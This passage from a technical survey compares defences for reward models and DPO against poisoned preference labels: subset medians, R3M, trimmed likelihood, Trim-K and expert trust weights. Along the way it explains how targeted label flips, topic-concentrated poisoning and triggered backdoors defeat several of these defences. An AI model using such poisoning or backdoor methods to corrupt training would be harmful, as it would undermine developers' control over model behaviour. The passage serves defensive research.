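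Another of their rules is close to a median: it gives each token the third-highest of four models' probabilities, the lower of the two middle values. When one of the four models had learned from bad medical advice, 1 of 80 medical answers was bad. With two such models the number rose to 13, and with three to 36. The protection therefore weakened when half the models had learned from bad advice and largely failed when more had, as expected of a median. The models shared their training data apart from the medical examples, so honest disagreement was much smaller than it would be between annotators.

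Narang and colleagues name reward models and reinforcement learning as a next step, and have not tested sources that adapt to the combination rule. A distilled reward model would have little chance to learn the backdoor if no triggered prompt appeared in the distillation set, which is an advantage over using the subset models with fixed weights. But on responses unlike any in that set, its scores would come from a single network, whose errors the twenty models could no longer override.

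## Fitting one model robustly to all the labels

The main alternative to splitting the labels is to train a single reward model on all n of them and change the training so that false labels do less damage. This avoids the accuracy lost by training on small subsets, and only one model has to score responses. The methods differ in which labels they discount and in how much the developer must know about the attack.

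### A correction term for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed R3M, which gives every label its own correction δ. Let the gap be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. R3M replaces the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with gap + δ, so a surprising label can count as an annotator's error instead of changing the scores. Each correction has a cost, and training minimises the sum over all labels of

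−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + δ)))) + λ|δ|

where λ is between 0 and 1. As in the Lasso, a penalty on absolute size sets many of the corrections to exactly zero. The algorithm alternates between corrections and scores:

1. Compute the gaps for a batch of labels with the current reward model.
2. Set each δ to ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, or to zero if that is negative.
3. Hold the corrections fixed and take one gradient step on the model's weights.

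The second step is a formula, so R3M takes hardly more computation than ordinary training. Whenever δ is positive, gap + δ equals ln(1/λ − 1), the label's probability is 1 − λ, and its pull on the score gap is λ. R3M therefore caps every label's pull at λ, without ever reducing it to zero, and leaves weaker pulls unchanged. A label that contradicts a gap of 2 normally has a pull of 0.88, which λ = 0.5 reduces to 0.5.

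This kind of cap strengthens whichever side has the majority. The table shows the earlier examples with λ = 0.5, where honest people choose response A 90% of the time and the true gap is 2.20.

| Labels | Share won by A | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false labels | 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 10% flipped at random | 82% | 1.52 | 2.09 |
| Two thirds false, all for B | 30% | −0.85 | −1.30 |

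When labels are flipped at random, R3M undoes most of the damage. When the labels are clean, it treats the honest minority labels as errors and exaggerates the gap. In the third row, an attacker has concentrated 1% of all labels on one topic, so the honest labels on that topic are the surprising ones. R3M caps their influence and ends up further from the truth than ordinary training. A λ closer to 1 weakens all three effects.

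### What supports R3M

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for the case where every prompt and response has its own score. If s of the n labels are corrupted, the mean squared error of the score gaps is at most a constant times (4s + C × the number of prompt–response combinations)/n. The reward would be about as accurate as one learned from clean data, as long as s is not much larger than the number of combinations. A fixed share of false labels would leave an error that more data cannot remove.

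However, the theorem uses λ = 1 in the notation above, a penalty high enough to make every correction zero. Raising δ by one unit adds 1 to the penalty but lowers the rest of the loss by less than 1. The estimate in the theorem is therefore the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer R3M to that fit, and the case for R3M rests on its experiments.

Some of these experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of error. R3M matched or beat ordinary training in almost every case, with the clearest gains when errors were frequent. The exception was a test that flipped the 6.25% of labels with the largest true differences in reward. Of the three kinds of error, this one most resembles an attack, and R3M did help when a larger share of labels was flipped.

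The language experiments applied the same correction to DPO with Llama-2 7B, without adding false labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the model's answers from before and after preference training.

| | Dialogue, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| DPO after filtering out suspect labels | 53.3% | 63.2% |
| SLiC-HF, another preference method | 62.6% | 59.5% |
| DPO with R3M | 63.5% | 62.3% |

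R3M did well on both tasks, though its lead over SLiC-HF in dialogue was well within the margin of error. It gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets contain mistakes, although sincere minority opinions would produce the same pattern. R3M also beat plain DPO after the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random. They did not test a targeted attack on a language model.

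### Discarding the least likely labels

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make much weaker assumptions about the attacker, who can see the whole dataset and rewrite any share ε of it, including the responses. But they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the developer knows ε or an upper limit on it.

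Their estimator is a trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the weights and the 1 − ε share of the labels that fit each other best:

1. Rank the labels by their probability under the current weights and drop the least likely share ε.
2. Refit the weights to the remaining labels.
3. Repeat until the likelihood improves by less than ε².

This kind of trimming handles false labels but not manipulated features, so the method first rescales the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and removes extreme ones. It then chooses a policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data.

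How much the policy loses depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. The last column gives only the power of ε, without the constants.

| What the comparisons must cover | Growth of the loss | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | roughly ε | 0.01 |
| The directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| The target policy's average features, in a different technical sense | √ε | 0.10 |

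With full coverage, the fitted weights are close to the true ones. If coverage is only partial, many different weights explain the data almost equally well, so Mandal and colleagues keep all of them and choose a policy that does well under the least favourable of them, much as the pessimistic median does. The loss scales with the fourth root of the proportion of false labels, so a hundredfold reduction in false labels reduces the loss only by a factor of about three.

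Even the strongest result tolerates few false labels when there are many features. The theorem requires the average squared feature difference between the two responses to be at least 5ε in every direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the squared differences sum to at most 4 over all d directions. Some direction therefore averages at most 4/d, so ε cannot exceed 0.8/d. That limit is 0.8% for 100 features and 0.02% for the 4,096 features in LLaMA-7B's last layer. The theorem also requires at least about d/ε² single-turn comparisons, multiplied by an unspecified constant. For 100 features and ε = 0.8%, that is about 1.6 million before multiplying by the constant.

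The same condition excludes the attack on a single topic. Suppose the two responses about the medicine differ by 1 in a feature that no other comparison involves. With 1.5% of the labels on that topic, the average squared difference is 0.015, but ε = 1% requires at least 0.05. No algorithm can avoid this limit, because when two thirds of the labels on a topic are false and nothing else bears on it, the labels alone can't show which ones are true. Trimming would not remove the false labels, because the dataset contains thousands of honest minority votes on other topics that look less likely.

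*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents that share an environment but have their own rewards. Each comparison has one label per agent. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The error is the total that the agents could still gain through such changes. With full coverage, this error again grows roughly as ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, the error grows as √ε, and it is not known whether a better rate is possible.

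Both algorithms are, in general, too slow to run. A third reaches the √ε rate in more reasonable time by finding a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices. Nika and colleagues keep the rewards linear partly because they know of no corruption-robust likelihood method for more general models. They leave experiments to future work, while Mandal and colleagues report only a preliminary simulation in a grid world. Nobody has yet shown that these guarantees are useful for a language model.

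### Counting labels or counting subsets

Fitting one model with a trimmed loss can give a guarantee that depends only on the number of false labels, not on where they fall. If the fit withstands 0.8% corruption, it withstands any 800 false labels among 100,000. A median of twenty subset models may withstand only nine false labels if each is in a different subset, but it withstands 45,000 if they all lie in the same nine subsets. Which guarantee is better depends on whether the false labels come from a few people who each supply many or are spread thinly across the whole dataset.

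Trimming requires the developer to guess ε in advance. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, trimming discards honest labels. The median has no such setting, although choosing the number of subsets involves a similar guess. The median's geometric lemma also covers neural networks, whereas the theorem for trimming depends on linear rewards throughout.

Robust fitting still has the advantage in data and computation, but for large networks the evidence for it is also experimental and comes mainly from tests with random label errors.

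### Trimming by potential damage

Yang and colleagues designed their October 2026 defence specifically to counter deliberate label flips in DPO. The attacker may flip any K labels. The defender knows an upper limit on K but has no clean labels for comparison.

In a model with fixed features, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. The vector's length is β times the distance between the two responses' features, which is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label. The developer can therefore use this length to rank all comparisons by potential damage before training. The Trim-K defence deletes the K most dangerous ones, without trying to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps them with reduced weight.

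Let S be the sum of the K largest potential shifts, δ the largest one that remains after trimming, and N the number of comparisons. The gradient then differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term accounts for the honest information that trimming discards, and the second for flipped labels among the comparisons that remain. But an attacker can shift the gradient of undefended DPO by at most S/N, so this guarantee is always weaker than the one for using no defence. A tighter version replaces the first term with the actual bias from trimming, which the defender cannot calculate without clean labels.

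The main experiment flipped 30% of 160,000 Reddit comparisons, far more than most published attacks use. The policies were linear in 384 fixed features. The table shows how far each policy is from the one that DPO learns from clean labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate responses. Lower is better. Regularisation here means a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

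| | Random flips | Most damaging comparisons flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in the data distribution | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against an attack that flipped exactly the comparisons it deletes. In the targeted attack, which steered the model towards a chosen policy, it deleted only 42% of the flipped labels, and Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement against this attack came from regularisation, and WDPO did better still. rDPO was by far the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack, so tests with random noise are not a reliable guide to how well a defence handles targeted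 attacks.

The defence works less well against smaller attacks. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels on Reddit data, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, all the regularised methods produced policies further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did. On HH-RLHF, for example, the distance was 0.039, compared with 0.015 for DPO. With 30% flipped, regularised Trim-K reached 0.071 on that dataset, compared with 0.072 for regularisation alone and 0.120 for DPO.

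Choosing K is also difficult. In a further test with 20% of the labels flipped, the developers picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out data. In 21 of 36 cases, the chosen K was below the true number of flips, so the guarantee did not apply. A real defender could not choose K this way, because they would have no clean policy to compare with.

Yang and colleagues also tried a small neural policy with eight hidden units. In this policy, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so the original ranking becomes outdated. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO ended at 0.213, DPO with regularisation at 0.141 and regularised Trim-K at 0.115. Recomputing the ranking every 500 steps lowered the Trim-K figure to 0.106. This is encouraging, but results from such a small network are little evidence about networks with billions of weights.

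### Votes within batches and trust in experts

Two other methods lie between fitting one model and taking a vote. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) starts with a set of candidate rewards and uses comparisons to narrow it down. A single false label could rule out the true reward, so the method collects labels in batches and uses voting within each batch, keeping a candidate if it agrees with enough of the labels.

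Suppose a batch has 100 labels and a candidate must agree with at least 80. The true reward then survives as long as no more than 20 labels contradict it. Honest mistakes and disagreements count towards this limit. If people choose the better response 90% of the time, about ten honest labels will contradict the true reward. Because elimination is permanent, an attacker can remove the true reward by getting enough false labels into a single batch. By contrast, the attacker would have to corrupt ten subsets to defeat a median of twenty models.

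TriTrust-PBRL (January 2026) learns how much to trust each expert while it learns a shared reward. One way to do this is to multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a weight for the expert who gave the label. A weight near zero makes the expert's labels uninformative, and a negative weight reverses them, so even labels from an expert who always lies become useful. Unlike a separate model for each expert, the shared reward is trained on every expert's labels.

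Such weights have two weaknesses. First, reversing the sign of every weight and every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone are not enough to tell which of two opposed groups is honest. Training has to start by assuming that most experts are trustworthy. Second, each expert has a single weight for overall reliability, so an attacker who answers honestly except when a trigger appears would get a high weight. A median that the developer recomputes for every prompt is less vulnerable to this attack.

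### Robust fitting inside each subset

A developer can combine the two approaches by training each subset model with a robust method and then taking the median of the models' scores. None of the works described here tests this combination, but simple calculations show when it should help.

Suppose fifty annotators supply equal numbers of labels. Ten are malicious and always choose B. The other forty would choose A 90% of the time, but carelessness flips 10% of their labels. The true score gap is 2.20. The table gives the fitted gap when labels are plentiful and λ = 0.5.

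| | Ordinary training | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| One model on all labels | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Median of fifty annotators' models | 1.52 | 2.09 |

The median removes nearly all the influence of the malicious annotators but none of the shared bias from careless labels. R3M reduces that bias, but it cannot correct a malicious annotator's subset, because the labels there all agree with one another. The combination therefore uses robust fitting to reduce the effect of scattered errors within a subset and the median to protect against subsets that robust fitting cannot correct. The figure of 2.09 overstates how well the combination works, because without careless labels it would overshoot to 2.83. A developer would need some trusted labels to choose λ.

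The combination is much less attractive if the attacker can place labels in any subset. If a robust fit withstands a fixed share of false labels regardless of dataset size, splitting the data halves the protection, as in the earlier calculation for attacks that need a fixed share.

Small subsets also make robust fitting harder. With 100 features, the theorem for trimming would require about 1.6 million comparisons in each subset, or 32 million for twenty subsets. When the data is split by annotator, no single trimming share suits every subset, because the proportion of false labels ranges from almost none to almost all. It is sensible to trim enough to cover ordinary carelessness and rely on the median to limit the influence of malicious annotators.

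Defence against backdoors depends almost entirely on the median. R3M and trimming discount labels to which the model assigns low probability, but no honest labels contradict the backdoor, so the attacker's labels become probable once the model has learned the association between trigger and label. Splitting the data by annotator can still confine those labels to some of the subsets.
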